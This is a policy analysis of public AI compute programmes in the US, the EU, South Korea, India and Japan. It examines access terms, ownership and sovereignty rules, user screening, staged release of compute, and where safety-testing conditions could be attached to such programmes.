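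This could be awkward for researchers who study the donors' own models. For example, a university team might apply for OpenAI credits to test how easily someone could talk an OpenAI model out of its safeguards. OpenAI has a representative on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants can ask to keep their proposal hidden from private partners only if they request government-funded resources alone, and these don't include OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI might welcome the research, and the pilot lists "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project, but the team still needs the cooperation of the company it is scrutinising. A team that tests a downloadable model on a university supercomputer avoids this problem.

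NSF has one possible way to ask more of donors. Its plan for the operations centre includes setting "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources". The centre could use this to require, for example, that a company show how it protects researchers' data before its service joins NAIRR. Requiring every donated model to be tested first by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, would be harder to justify as a security requirement. A donor that disliked a requirement could leave, and would lose little beyond some goodwill and the chance to get students used to its products.

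The operations centre will also have a chance to revise the terms for users. NSF expects it to submit a plan for handling allocations and user support within 12 months of the award, and will review its performance after 24 months. A safety question for large training projects would be easier to include in that plan than to add later.

NSF also plans to rely on partners for regional compute. It has announced a $100 million programme for up to ten AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which states, universities, charities and companies pool their resources. NSF will pay for coordination, workforce development and faculty training in each hub, and expects the partners to contribute the compute. NSF could still attach conditions to its own money, but the partners who pay for the chips will have a strong claim to decide how people use them.

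### The Task Force's plan and the bills in Congress

The NAIRR Task Force had proposed a more elaborate system. Its final report, in January 2023, recommended a budget of $2.6 billion over six years and an Ethics Advisory Board. The board would help the operator develop ways to assess proposed research and the resources offered for their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Users would have regular training on these subjects. For security, the Task Force recommended federal standards and the "Five Safes", a framework from official statistics that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

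The pilot has adopted only parts of this. Applicants must declare restrictions such as health-privacy rules or export controls on code, and the pilot now offers a secure environment for analysing sensitive federal data. But the application process has no separate ethics review, and the operations centre still has to work out security requirements for the whole programme.

Even the full plan would not have amounted to safety testing for AI models. In the Five Safes, a "safe output" is a result that does not reveal confidential information about the people in the data, so a model could pass that check and still help someone write malicious software. The proposed ethics review came closer, because reviewers could have stopped a worrying project before it received compute, but they would have judged a proposal rather than a finished model.

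Congress has been considering writing NAIRR into law since July 2023, when members introduced the first CREATE AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. The House science committee approved an amended substitute 29–0 on 25 June 2026, and Congress had taken no further action on the bill by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*. The House bill would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and industry, without new federal appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. That arrangement would make it even harder for NSF to impose terms that donors don't want.

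Four senators introduced their own version in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would admit much the same users as the pilot and let the directors of NSF and the White House science office approve other organisations, which could include a large company. The bill would exclude people who work for certain foreign governments and apply existing federal rules on research security, which mainly address foreign interference. NSF could charge some users a fee but would have to keep a free tier.

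The Senate bill is weaker on openness than the pilot. It directs NSF to "encourage" users to make the software they develop open-source, while the pilot requires them to make research products available. The bill has no ethics review, no privacy review and no provision on the safety of trained models. NSF would have to set up an application process and could perhaps use it to ask about safety, but a company that objected to compulsory testing could point out that Congress had listed the requirements it wanted and did not include testing.

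The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader discussion draft from June, addresses the governance of frontier AI in its first title and NAIRR separately in a later one.

### State programmes in New York and California

Empire AI is a consortium of New York research institutions that shares computing facilities partly funded by the state. The project leader and all users must belong to a member institution and live in the United States, unless the director makes an exception. The July 2025 terms, set out in Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources*, require researchers to follow their own institution's standards of ethical and scientific integrity, but add no safety standard. The same risky project might therefore face a thorough review at one university and almost none at another.

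Empire AI also requires less openness than NAIRR. Users must acknowledge the facility in their papers, and Empire AI publishes a summary of each project, including a statement of its broader impact. The terms do not require users to release models, and Empire AI claims no intellectual property in users' data. A team that built something hazardous could therefore keep it private without breaking the agreement.

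Researchers in the NAIRR pilot must submit a brief report and a one-slide summary a month after their allocation ends, and they cannot get another allocation until they do. They have already used their compute by then, but most academics will want more, which gives them a reason to comply. Empire AI could ask for a safety evaluation on the same terms. This would work best with teams that expect to return, and would do little to make a start-up comply if it needed the machine only once.

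SB 53, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute once the legislature funds the work. The law also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties apply whether or not a developer uses CalCompute, but the cluster's future user agreement could extend similar duties to developers too small for the law to cover.

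## European Union: AI Factories and AI gigafactories

The EU has two public compute programmes for AI. The AI Factories offer computing time and technical help on publicly funded supercomputers. The gigafactories would be several times larger, and none exists yet. Private consortia would build and run them, and public bodies would buy a share of the computing time. Both programmes belong to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers.

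A gigafactory involves two sets of conditions. The consortium that builds it accepts duties towards the EU, such as keeping data in Europe. A developer who trains a model there accepts the terms of whoever provides the computing time. The gigafactory tender describes the consortium's duties in great detail but includes little about the developer's terms.

### AI Factories

In July 2026 EuroHPC JU was setting up 19 AI Factories and 13 associated centres called antennas, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). They offer free, customised support to start-ups and other small companies. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on the supercomputers through access calls. JUPITER in Germany is the benchmark for the most powerful AI Factory. Its capacity equals about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications*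 (2026), the main document in the gigafactory tender. That is more than four times the number of comparable chips in Isambard-AI.

The title of Regulation 2024/1732, which added the AI Factories to EuroHPC JU's work, includes the aim to "boost European leadership in trustworthy artificial intelligence". EU policy usually takes trustworthy AI to mean lawful, ethical and robust AI, so safety testing would fit the programme's purpose. But an aim in a title does not oblige a start-up to do anything. A testing duty would have to appear in the access call or in the start-up's agreement with the computing centre, along with a standard against which the centre could check compliance. For example, a call could require a company to submit test results when it applies for a further allocation.

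### How the EU would pay for a gigafactory

Regulation 2026/150, adopted in January 2026, extended EuroHPC JU's work to gigafactories. EuroHPC JU expects each one to need at least €4 billion to €5 billion of investment. A document published by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave a slightly lower estimate and used the size of the investment to justify an industry-led approach.

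A member state that wants to host a gigafactory must promise in advance to pay its share if EuroHPC JU selects a site on its territory. The state has no part in judging the bids, according to a question-and-answer note that EuroHPC JU wrote before the tender opened. Eighteen member states have joined the purchase, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies then bid to build a facility in one of two sizes. EuroHPC JU ranks the bids and offers contracts to the top bidders, as far as its budget allows.

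| | Medium-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per facility | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money over both phases, per facility | €500 million | €1 billion |

The table counts chips in H100 equivalents. EuroHPC JU wants consortia to install newer and faster models, so the actual numbers could be lower.

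The EU may contribute no more than 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more participating countries must at least match its contribution. If a gigafactory cost €5 billion, including €3.5 billion for computing infrastructure, the EU could contribute up to €595 million. If the host country contributed the same amount, the public total would be €1.19 billion, or about 24 per cent of the full cost. To receive the maximum of €1 billion from the EU, a consortium would have to spend nearly €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure.

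Prospective bidders have complained about this gap. According to industry experts cited in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays reporting by the news site Reporter, the advertised public share of 34 per cent excludes buildings, grid connections, staff and electricity. The article also claims that the share covers only the chips, but this seems too narrow, since EuroHPC JU's earlier note includes memory, storage, networking, cooling and software among the eligible costs.

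The regulation lets public bodies provide their share either as a grant towards the equipment or as an advance commitment to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU at first expected each consortium to choose between the two, but the tender offers only the advance purchase. The consortium therefore has to finance the facility itself. Once the facility is working, the public bodies pay for their computing time in instalments over five years. EuroHPC JU calls this role "strategic anchor customer" and expects generous discounts in return.

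Paying in instalments also helps with enforcement, because a gigafactory's public customers would still owe payments for years after it opened. If the contract allowed it, they could use those payments to hold the consortium to its promises. They would not have this leverage over a start-up that had already trained its model on the public share.

The expansion gives EuroHPC JU another chance to check the consortium's conduct. Only about €1 billion of the EU's maximum contribution is committed. The remaining €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034 and on each consortium having met its contractual obligations. This applies staged release to a whole facility. Each expansion also needs a new contract, which could include new terms, although the framework contract signed at the start presumably limits how much they can differ. The weakness is that a consortium may not do much to earn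 money that the EU has not yet budgeted.

### Ownership and control

Regulation 2026/150 restricts or excludes companies from non-participating countries if their involvement would conflict with the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The tender applies this rule fairly leniently, allowing companies from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, to join a consortium. American and Japanese firms therefore qualify, as do companies from countries that are associated with certain EU research programmes or have a suitable cooperation agreement.

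The strict rule applies to the coordinator, the member that leads the consortium, which must be incorporated in the EU and controlled by EU owners. EuroHPC JU defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence, whether through a majority stake, special voting rights, the choice of directors, or commercial and financial links. An American cloud company could therefore join a consortium led by a French telecoms group, but it could not control that group through a veto or a loan. The coordinator must also have real authority over the project, which prevents a foreign company from running it behind a European figurehead.

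The hosting entity, which operates the facility, must be established in an EU member state, and the site must be in the EU. A Public Governance Body would oversee each gigafactory and have to authorise any substantial change in its ownership, finances or legal structure, or any significant shift in its purpose. Without that rule, European owners could win the contract and then sell the facility to a buyer that would not have qualified.

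The control rules do not require European technology from the start. EuroHPC JU expects consortia to run a European-controlled software stack within four years of a gigafactory's opening, and it encourages but does not require European chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A gigafactory could therefore be European-owned but depend on American suppliers for its most important parts.

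### Security and data

Consortia must store and process all data from a gigafactory's core activities, including usage logs and other metadata, in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state. EuroHPC JU is particularly worried that a foreign government could use its own laws to demand access to the data. Qualified staff of the coordinator or hosting entity must perform critical operations within the EU, and the consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to entities established outside the EU.

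These rules mostly protect developers from outsiders and place few demands on the developers themselves. EuroHPC JU wants companies to be certain that their "proprietary AI models remain under their exclusive control". The operator's duty to protect its users could make a dangerous model harder to steal while it is on the machine, but that protection would end once the developer copied the model to a poorly secured computer elsewhere.

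A gigafactory operator that hosts sensitive work (research with both civilian and military uses, or simulations of critical infrastructure) must adopt enhanced security measures in line with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. It is not clear that a general-purpose language model with strong hacking abilities would count as sensitive work. The developer may not discover those abilities until training is well under way, after the operator has chosen the level of security.

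The facility's location, control of the coordinator and the number of chips are eligibility conditions, so EuroHPC JU will reject a bid that falls short on any of them. Evaluators will score data governance, user screening and protection for sensitive work. One scored item, worth up to eight points, combines these sovereignty and security principles with the project's objectives and general technical quality. All three are also minimum requirements, and EuroHPC JU must reject any bid that does not comply with them. A consortium that refused to screen users would presumably be rejected, but one with a mediocre screening plan might make up the points elsewhere.

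### Foreign cloud companies as customers

The main exception to these rules concerns the gigafactories' largest customers. Public bodies would buy only part of the computing time, so a consortium has to sell the rest and may sign up global cloud companies as its own anchor customers. Such a company could rent thousands of chips and resell the time. The tender allows it to keep "operational autonomy" over that capacity, and its services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions, including the rule on keeping data in the EU.

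The gigafactories are supposed to reduce Europe's dependence on a few foreign technology companies, but *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, argues that those companies are likely to be among the customers most able to make the facilities profitable. Open Future points out that data-centre operators in Europe already lease much of their new space to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, because long contracts with these customers bring a faster return on investment. It also questions whether European developers will need facilities of this size.

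EuroHPC JU gives commercial reasons for the exception. It wants an "inclusive" market with a range of customers, and it expects specialised cloud providers to help a gigafactory start work quickly and cover its costs in the first phase. Bidders must have a time-bound plan to widen their customer base to the rest of the European AI sector. The argument has some merit, since an unused gigafactory would do little for European independence. But the tender's main sections set no maximum share for foreign customers and no date by which that share must fall, so an operator with a profitable ten-year contract would have little reason to widen its customer base quickly.

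The exception does not cover user screening. EuroHPC JU requires the facility to supervise and screen final users across its entire capacity, "without exception", including capacity that a cloud company resells. For example, an American provider might rent 20,000 chips in a gigafactory, and a laboratory in a third country might want to use 500 of them. The provider may run its own software and hold the laboratory's data under its own terms, but it cannot accept the laboratory as a customer unless the laboratory passes the gigafactory's screening. If the request raises concerns about EU security or interests, the Public Governance Body must approve it first.

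Screening on that scale may be difficult. Large cloud providers have many customers, who may have customers of their own, and a provider may be reluctant to identify them all to the gigafactory's operator. The operator would also be monitoring a company that provides much of its rental income.

### What a developer would have to accept

The Commission has said that technologies developed in the gigafactories will follow EU safety and ethics standards. However, the tender's minimum requirements do not oblige developers to test models or meet safety standards beyond what existing law requires. To the extent that the Commission's statement is true, it is mainly because of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to test the largest models they sell in the EU, wherever they train them.

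The tender requires the consortium to implement the gigafactory project in compliance with the Act and EU data-protection law. This clause would cover a ready-made chatbot that the consortium offered to public bodies, but it does not obviously extend to a model that a customer trains on rented chips. The ethics clause in the Isambard-AI grant has a similar limit.

Another passage requires each gigafactory to be "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI", governed by "European values and law". The assurances that follow are about keeping data within the EU's legal boundaries, placing core operations under EU jurisdiction and making the infrastructure independent of foreign entities. None of them concerns what a model can do, so a consortium could give them all while one of its customers trained a model that was dangerously good at designing pathogens.

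The opening recitals in a Council of the EU text of the amending regulation mention the AI Act and "responsible innovation". Recitals explain why lawmakers adopted a law and can help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties of their own.

Some of the services that public bodies plan to buy could make models safer. Half of the first purchase from a medium-scale gigafactory, and 40 per cent from a large one, would go on ready-to-use AI services. EuroHPC JU says these include "AI guardrails for safety and compliance" and tools for checking whether a system follows the AI Act. A hospital adapting a language model could use the guardrails to block harmful answers. The consortium must provide these services, but developers do not have to use them.

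Screening is the requirement most likely to affect every developer. It focuses on who the users are, especially those from outside the EU, so a European company with a risky project would probably pass. The operator will have to collect information before granting access, and it could also ask what the customer intends to train and how large the model will be. It could then require a security plan for the riskiest projects. Adding these questions to an existing check would cost much less than setting up a separate review.

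A testing duty would fit best in the agreements for the public share of the computing time. Under EuroHPC JU's earlier note, each member state manages and allocates the capacity it receives. Denmark could therefore require developers to have large models tested before release while Poland did not, and a company with offices in both countries might apply in Poland to avoid the tests. A common clause agreed through EuroHPC JU would prevent this, but many governments would have to accept it.

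Even a common clause would apply only to the public share. A company that rents chips from the consortium at the commercial price receives no public compute, and the minimum requirements do not oblige the consortium to put a testing clause in that company's contract. To apply testing terms to every customer, the EU would have to include them in its own contract with the consortium and require the consortium to pass them on. EuroHPC JU has done this for user screening, which shows that it is willing to use its purchase to impose conditions on private customers too.

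### Audits and penalties

A gigafactory must pass a technical audit before it opens and payments begin, no later than 18 months after the consortium signs its contract. This audit is to confirm that the equipment is in place and ready for use, and an auditor could reasonably check physical security at the same time. EuroHPC JU would carry out another audit after the expansion. Neither audit would examine models, and customers would not yet have trained any there at the time of the first.

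According to an earlier, non-binding note from EuroHPC JU, a consortium that fails to complete the agreed project would probably face penalties or lose its contract. The details belong in the framework contract, and bidders accept a model version when they submit tenders. Each member of a joint bid is liable for all of the work, so a public body could pursue a solvent member if another collapsed. If a bidder gives false information, EuroHPC JU can fine it or exclude it from future contracts, which could deter a large contractor that regularly bids for EU work.

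The Public Governance Body has a weaker role in supervising users. It will regularly monitor what types of user have access and how the facility screens them. If it finds the screening inadequate, the tender allows it to "suggest additional measures". It can refuse a worrying foreign customer whose request is sent to it for approval, but the tender gives it no express power to suspend a European customer that breaks the rules. The operator would have to suspend that customer under their own agreement.

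### The delayed bids

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November, it gave bidders for the medium-scale facilities until 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes this second delay to the time member states needed to finish their budgets and commit their money. On 25 November, EuroHPC JU postponed the large-scale deadline again, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). At the end of November, there were therefore no winners or signed contracts from which to judge how the conditions work.

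Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, called the November delay "very regrettable" but pointed out that projects worth billions require several countries and companies to agree. She hoped work could begin within a year, according to the Portuguese business newspaper ECO (*Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026). The Commission had expected four or five participants in its first, non-binding round in 2025 but received 77 proposals.

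That enthusiasm seems to have faded as companies looked at the business case. Three participants in the process told Reporter that scepticism was growing, and industry experts doubted that enough European companies would rent chips to train their own models. Few of the reported complaints were about security or control. A lack of customers is a much bigger problem for a consortium than the cost of a screening system, but a bidder already unsure about the project might withdraw over any extra duty.

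Some governments are offering bidders more than the tender requires. Portugal has declared its planned bid a matter of national strategic interest, which guarantees the project a large grid connection if it wins. It has also been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, whose own consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. EuroHPC JU has so far given bidders more time without easing the terms. When it announced the extension on 5 November, it confirmed that the content of the call documents had not changed.

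## South Korea and India: compute for national model builders

South Korea gives a few companies far more compute than British or American researchers usually receive, and makes them compete to keep it. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT invited companies to build national "foundation models", general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. It planned to support up to five teams at first and later narrow them to two. Their models had to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's latest leading models, according to AI Matters. The government set aside around 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

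### The teams and their chips

In August 2025 the ministry chose teams led by LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud (part of Korea's largest search company) and NC AI, which comes from the video-game industry. LG, Upstage and NC AI were each to receive 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of its older H100s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

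SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no GPUs at first, because the government was renting chips from them for the other teams. They would qualify for GPU support only from the second half of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*. They could still receive data support, which included 2.8 billion won for each team to build its own datasets.

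| Team | GPU support from the state | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | From the first stage | In the final three |
| Upstage | From the first stage | In the final three |
| SK Telecom | From the third stage | In the final three |
| Naver Cloud | None before it was removed | Removed in January 2026 for lack of originality |
| NC AI | First stage only | Removed in January 2026 on its score |
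| Motif Technologies | Second stage only, after joining late | Removed in August 2026 on its score |

For the second stage, the ministry offered Motif 768 B200s, which it treated as equal to 512 B200s plus 512 H100s, according to The Asia Business Daily. By that measure, one B200 equals two H100s. If the 768 chips ran continuously for six months, they would supply about 6.7 million H100-hours, nearly five times the largest award in the UK's open access call. That is less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest commercial training runs.

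### Elimination as staged release

The ministry provides compute in stages of about six months. At the end of each stage, it evaluates the model each team has trained and gives chips for the next stage only to the successful teams. This staged release is harsher than the UK's Innovator round, where a team only had to show that its project was feasible, because a Korean team can do everything it promised and still lose its support if three others do better.

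The arrangement eases the usual timing problem with testing, because each stage produces a finished model that evaluators examine while the team still wants more chips. The ministry loses this advantage after the last evaluation, but it planned to support the two winners through 2027, so it could keep some leverage over them if their agreements allowed it to withdraw that support.

Elimination can also damage a company's reputation. Naver's share price fell 4.6 per cent on the day of the January result, according to ZDNet Korea's *K-AI 국가대표 대결 '3파전'으로…패자부활전 변수*, although the fall may have had other causes. In Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026), an industry official said people had worried from the beginning that eliminated companies would appear to lack technical ability. For a large company with its own chips, this damage may matter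 more than losing free GPU time.

The ministry has repeatedly changed the contest. It first planned to remove one team every six months and reach two finalists by the first half of 2027. In January 2026 it removed two teams at once and opened a call for a replacement. It also brought the final choice forward to the end of 2026, then postponed it to February 2027. 유 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?*, criticised the changes to the format and criteria. Some flexibility is sensible when AI is advancing quickly, but a team can fairly complain if it plans six months of training around one set of criteria and the ministry then judges it by another.

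### What counts as a model built from scratch

The ministry wanted models that South Korea could develop and control without foreign help. Its call excluded models made by fine-tuning (further training) foreign ones. Teams had to design their own models and carry out the pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

Two disputes in January 2026 tested this rule. Critics accused Upstage of copying its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, presented evidence the next day that his team had trained the model itself, which largely settled the matter, according to Dong-Ilbo's *네이버 탈락시킨 ‘프롬 스크래치’ 잣대··· 기술 효율보다 독자성 택한 과기부* (2026). Developers then began checking the other teams' models and found that Naver Cloud had used a vision encoder from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese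 company Alibaba.

An encoder converts images or sound into numbers that a language model can process. The ministry accepted that developers commonly reuse existing encoders, but it objected that Naver had done so without changing their parameters. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that teams must, at a minimum, reset a model's parameters and then train them themselves. He did not want teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

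Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model. The ministry said the explanation did not count because it came after the evaluation had finished, and that Naver had never asked about encoders beforehand. According to Dong-A Ilbo, Naver had assumed it could use an openly available encoder because it had designed the rest of the system and prepared the data itself.

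According to ZDNet Korea's *'독파모' 1차서 네이버·NC AI 동반 탈락…정부, 정예팀 1곳 추가 공모* (2026), Naver's total score put it among the top four, which would normally have been enough to advance. The ministry still removed it for failing the originality rule. NC AI was eliminated because of its score, according to the same report, but 박 wrote in *독자 AI 1차 결과…네이버·NC 탈락, 정예팀 새로 모집* that it also failed on originality. The ministry's briefing supports the first account of NC AI's elimination, since Ryu said every team except Naver had met the design and training requirements.

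Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor known for his work on machine translation, called Naver's disqualification unfortunate. He argued that a multimodal model's intelligence lies in how its main network combines text, images and sound, and that the ministry should keep its criteria flexible. Cho was about to join Upstage's team, which had just gained from Naver's removal, so his criticism is very unlikely to have been self-interested.

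I doubt that a frozen encoder poses much of a threat to Korean independence, since Alibaba could not take back a file that Naver had already downloaded.

 

A hidden flaw in someone else's component is a more realistic worry. Dong-A Ilbo compares the policy to defence procurement, where a country can need another government's permission to export a weapon that contains even one foreign part. The rule makes most sense as a way to ensure that Korean engineers learn to train every part of a model.

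The ministry was able to enforce the rule against Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, for several reasons. The rule was pass or fail, so a high score elsewhere could not make up for breaking it. Naver had disclosed the borrowed encoders in its own technical report, and the expert panel could study training logs as well as reports. The ministry could also still withhold later stages of support. But it had been vague about how the rule treated encoders, and it promised afterwards to make the standard more specific.

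### Open release

All five original teams promised to develop their models from scratch and release them on terms that allow commercial use, according to Inven Global. Ryu described open-source release as the participants' way of giving back to the wider industry.

At least some teams have done so. SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project* lists the licence for its first model, A.X K1, as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. LG has published the parameters of K-EXAONE 2.0. That model has 750 billion parameters and needs several powerful GPUs to run, so LG later offered free online access to the model's successor, 이 (2026) reported in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. Online access helps people who lack the hardware, but unlike published parameters, it does not let them inspect or modify the model.

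Motif made the broadest promise when it joined. It pledged to release its parameters, code and optimisation libraries for commercial use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI"*.

Openness made the originality rule easier to enforce, because outside developers could examine the models and report what they found. But if a later safety evaluation finds a problem in a published model, officials can only stop the team's next allocation.

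### Why the top-scoring model lost

Motif, a start-up that the ministry had turned down in 2025, won the replacement place ahead of Trillion Labs. It worked from February to July 2026, a month behind the others, and all four teams were evaluated in August. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) sets out the scoring.

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Highest score | Average of four teams |
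|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| National benchmark covering seven fields | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

The first item is an international index that combines several difficult tests. Motif's model scored 47 on it, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry seems to have given about a quarter of a point for each point on the index, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only about 2.5 points out of 100.

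Ryu acknowledged Motif's strong benchmark result but said it had done worse than the others on usability (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points and Upstage with 69.9. Those totals and the averages in the table imply that Motif scored between 65 and 67.5, so it lost by a small margin.

The company filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days. At the end of September, the other three teams were still the only ones left. The ministry had published the winner and average for each part but withheld the full rankings, saying they could harm the companies. Withholding them may protect the losing companies in general, but a company contesting its removal needs to know how it scored.

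The original performance target is a further difficulty. According to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, the best Korean model in August was 16 points behind the world leader on the same index, at about 75 per cent of the leader's score. The three teams that advanced were at 49 to 59 per cent. In January the ministry had reported that some teams exceeded 100 per cent, but it was comparing them with target models that each company had chosen for itself. A funder can easily check a numerical target only if it also fixes what the result is compared with.

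### Safety in the score

The Korean AI Safety Institute's tests do not appear in the published scoring. Safety was one of seven fields in the national benchmark, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the seven had equal weight, safety was worth about two points out of 100. Two points could matter in a close contest, but this benchmark did little to separate the teams. The average team earned 87 per cent of the marks on it, and the best only slightly more.

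The expert panel gave LG credit for managing AI risks as part of a broader judgement about strategy and results. A team with weak safeguards could make up the lost marks through its business plan or its popularity with users.

The institute tests models after they are released. The ministry said in August that it had evaluated 42 released models, and Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that Korea had no procedure for testing models before release. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), the government's first published safety evaluation of a Korean model, in December 2025, covered one by Kakao, which was not in the project.

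The ministry could have asked the institute to examine each team's model at the end of every stage. The ministry already collects technical reports and training logs, employs expert evaluators and has a pass-or-fail rule for originality. A minimum safety standard could work the same way, provided teams waited for the result before publishing.

### Which teams needed the state's chips

SK Telecom is the clearest case of a company that joined without needing the free compute. It planned to train its model on its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200s, and it passed two evaluations before it qualified for any state GPUs. It presumably joined for the data, the official "K-AI" title and the chance to supply public services. Threatening to withhold GPUs would have had little effect on it in the first year.

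Smaller teams depended more on state-provided compute. NC AI reportedly received its GPUs from Naver Cloud, a competitor, about a month late in a six-month stage, and it went on to lose on its score. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Naver delayed the chips on purpose, but a funder that rents compute from one contestant for another should at least extend the deadline when delivery is late.

The government can also influence these companies by buying their services. It planned to launch a public service called "AI for Everyone" on 15 December 2026, provided by groups led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT. At least half of each group's model use must come from models it designed and trained in Korea, and at least another 30 per cent from other Korean companies' models. State money does not cover the use of foreign models, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. These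 rules give even companies with their own chips a reason to care what the government counts as a Korean model. The quotas may also leave the public with a weaker service. On a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, the main Korean models scored between 8 and 14 in early December, while the leading American model scored 66.

### A larger project with the state as shareholder

The government has concluded that the contest alone will not produce a frontier model. In October 2026 it announced a separate project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, of which 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that companies would have to match the public investment with private money. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model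 project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the project is due to begin in March 2027, a month after the ministry picks the contest's two finalists.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that officials had first considered giving the work to those two finalists. He decided that a jump from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 would look like favouritism, so the ministry chose an open call and an equity investment, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*. The finalists may still have an advantage because the ministry reportedly intends to offer them a place first.

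Equity could give the government more lasting leverage than GPU time. A shareholder can have voting rights, a board seat or a veto over particular decisions, and keeps them after the company finishes training. The UK's Sovereign AI unit obtained only a chance to invest later. Korea could use a shareholder agreement to require testing before each release, including for models trained years after the original chips are obsolete.

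The government has not yet settled the terms. When members of parliament asked in October about the public stake and how the structure would protect the public interest, Bae said the government had decided only to use equity. He wants a model that can respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model which he described as strong in coding and reasoning. A Korean model with similar abilities would need much more careful testing than the ones in the present contest. The government will be in its strongest position to ask for that testing before it invests, while companies are still competing for the money.

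### India and Japan

The IndiaAI Mission also relies on private operators, but the system Indian officials have described has no elimination rounds. Buying GPU time in advance should help the government avoid a problem like NC AI's, because the government can tie an operator's payments to prompt delivery. Any duty to test or publish a model would still have to be in the start-up's agreement.

Japan has accepted less openness from some of the companies it supports. NEDO, the country's industrial technology agency, describes two projects with different release plans. AIdeaLab, which makes video-generation models, plans to publish a lightweight model and its source code, and to use another model in a commercial service for animation studios. ABEJA, which builds language models for businesses, plans to keep its post-trained model private and sell access through its own platform. Post-training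 turns a raw model into a useful assistant, so the private version is probably the one customers want most.

ABEJA's plan also includes continued pre-training, which normally starts from an already trained model. Unless ABEJA had trained that model itself, it would have failed Korea's originality rule. The Japanese approach uses much less compute and lets a small company reach a useful product sooner, while Korea spends more so that its engineers learn the whole process.

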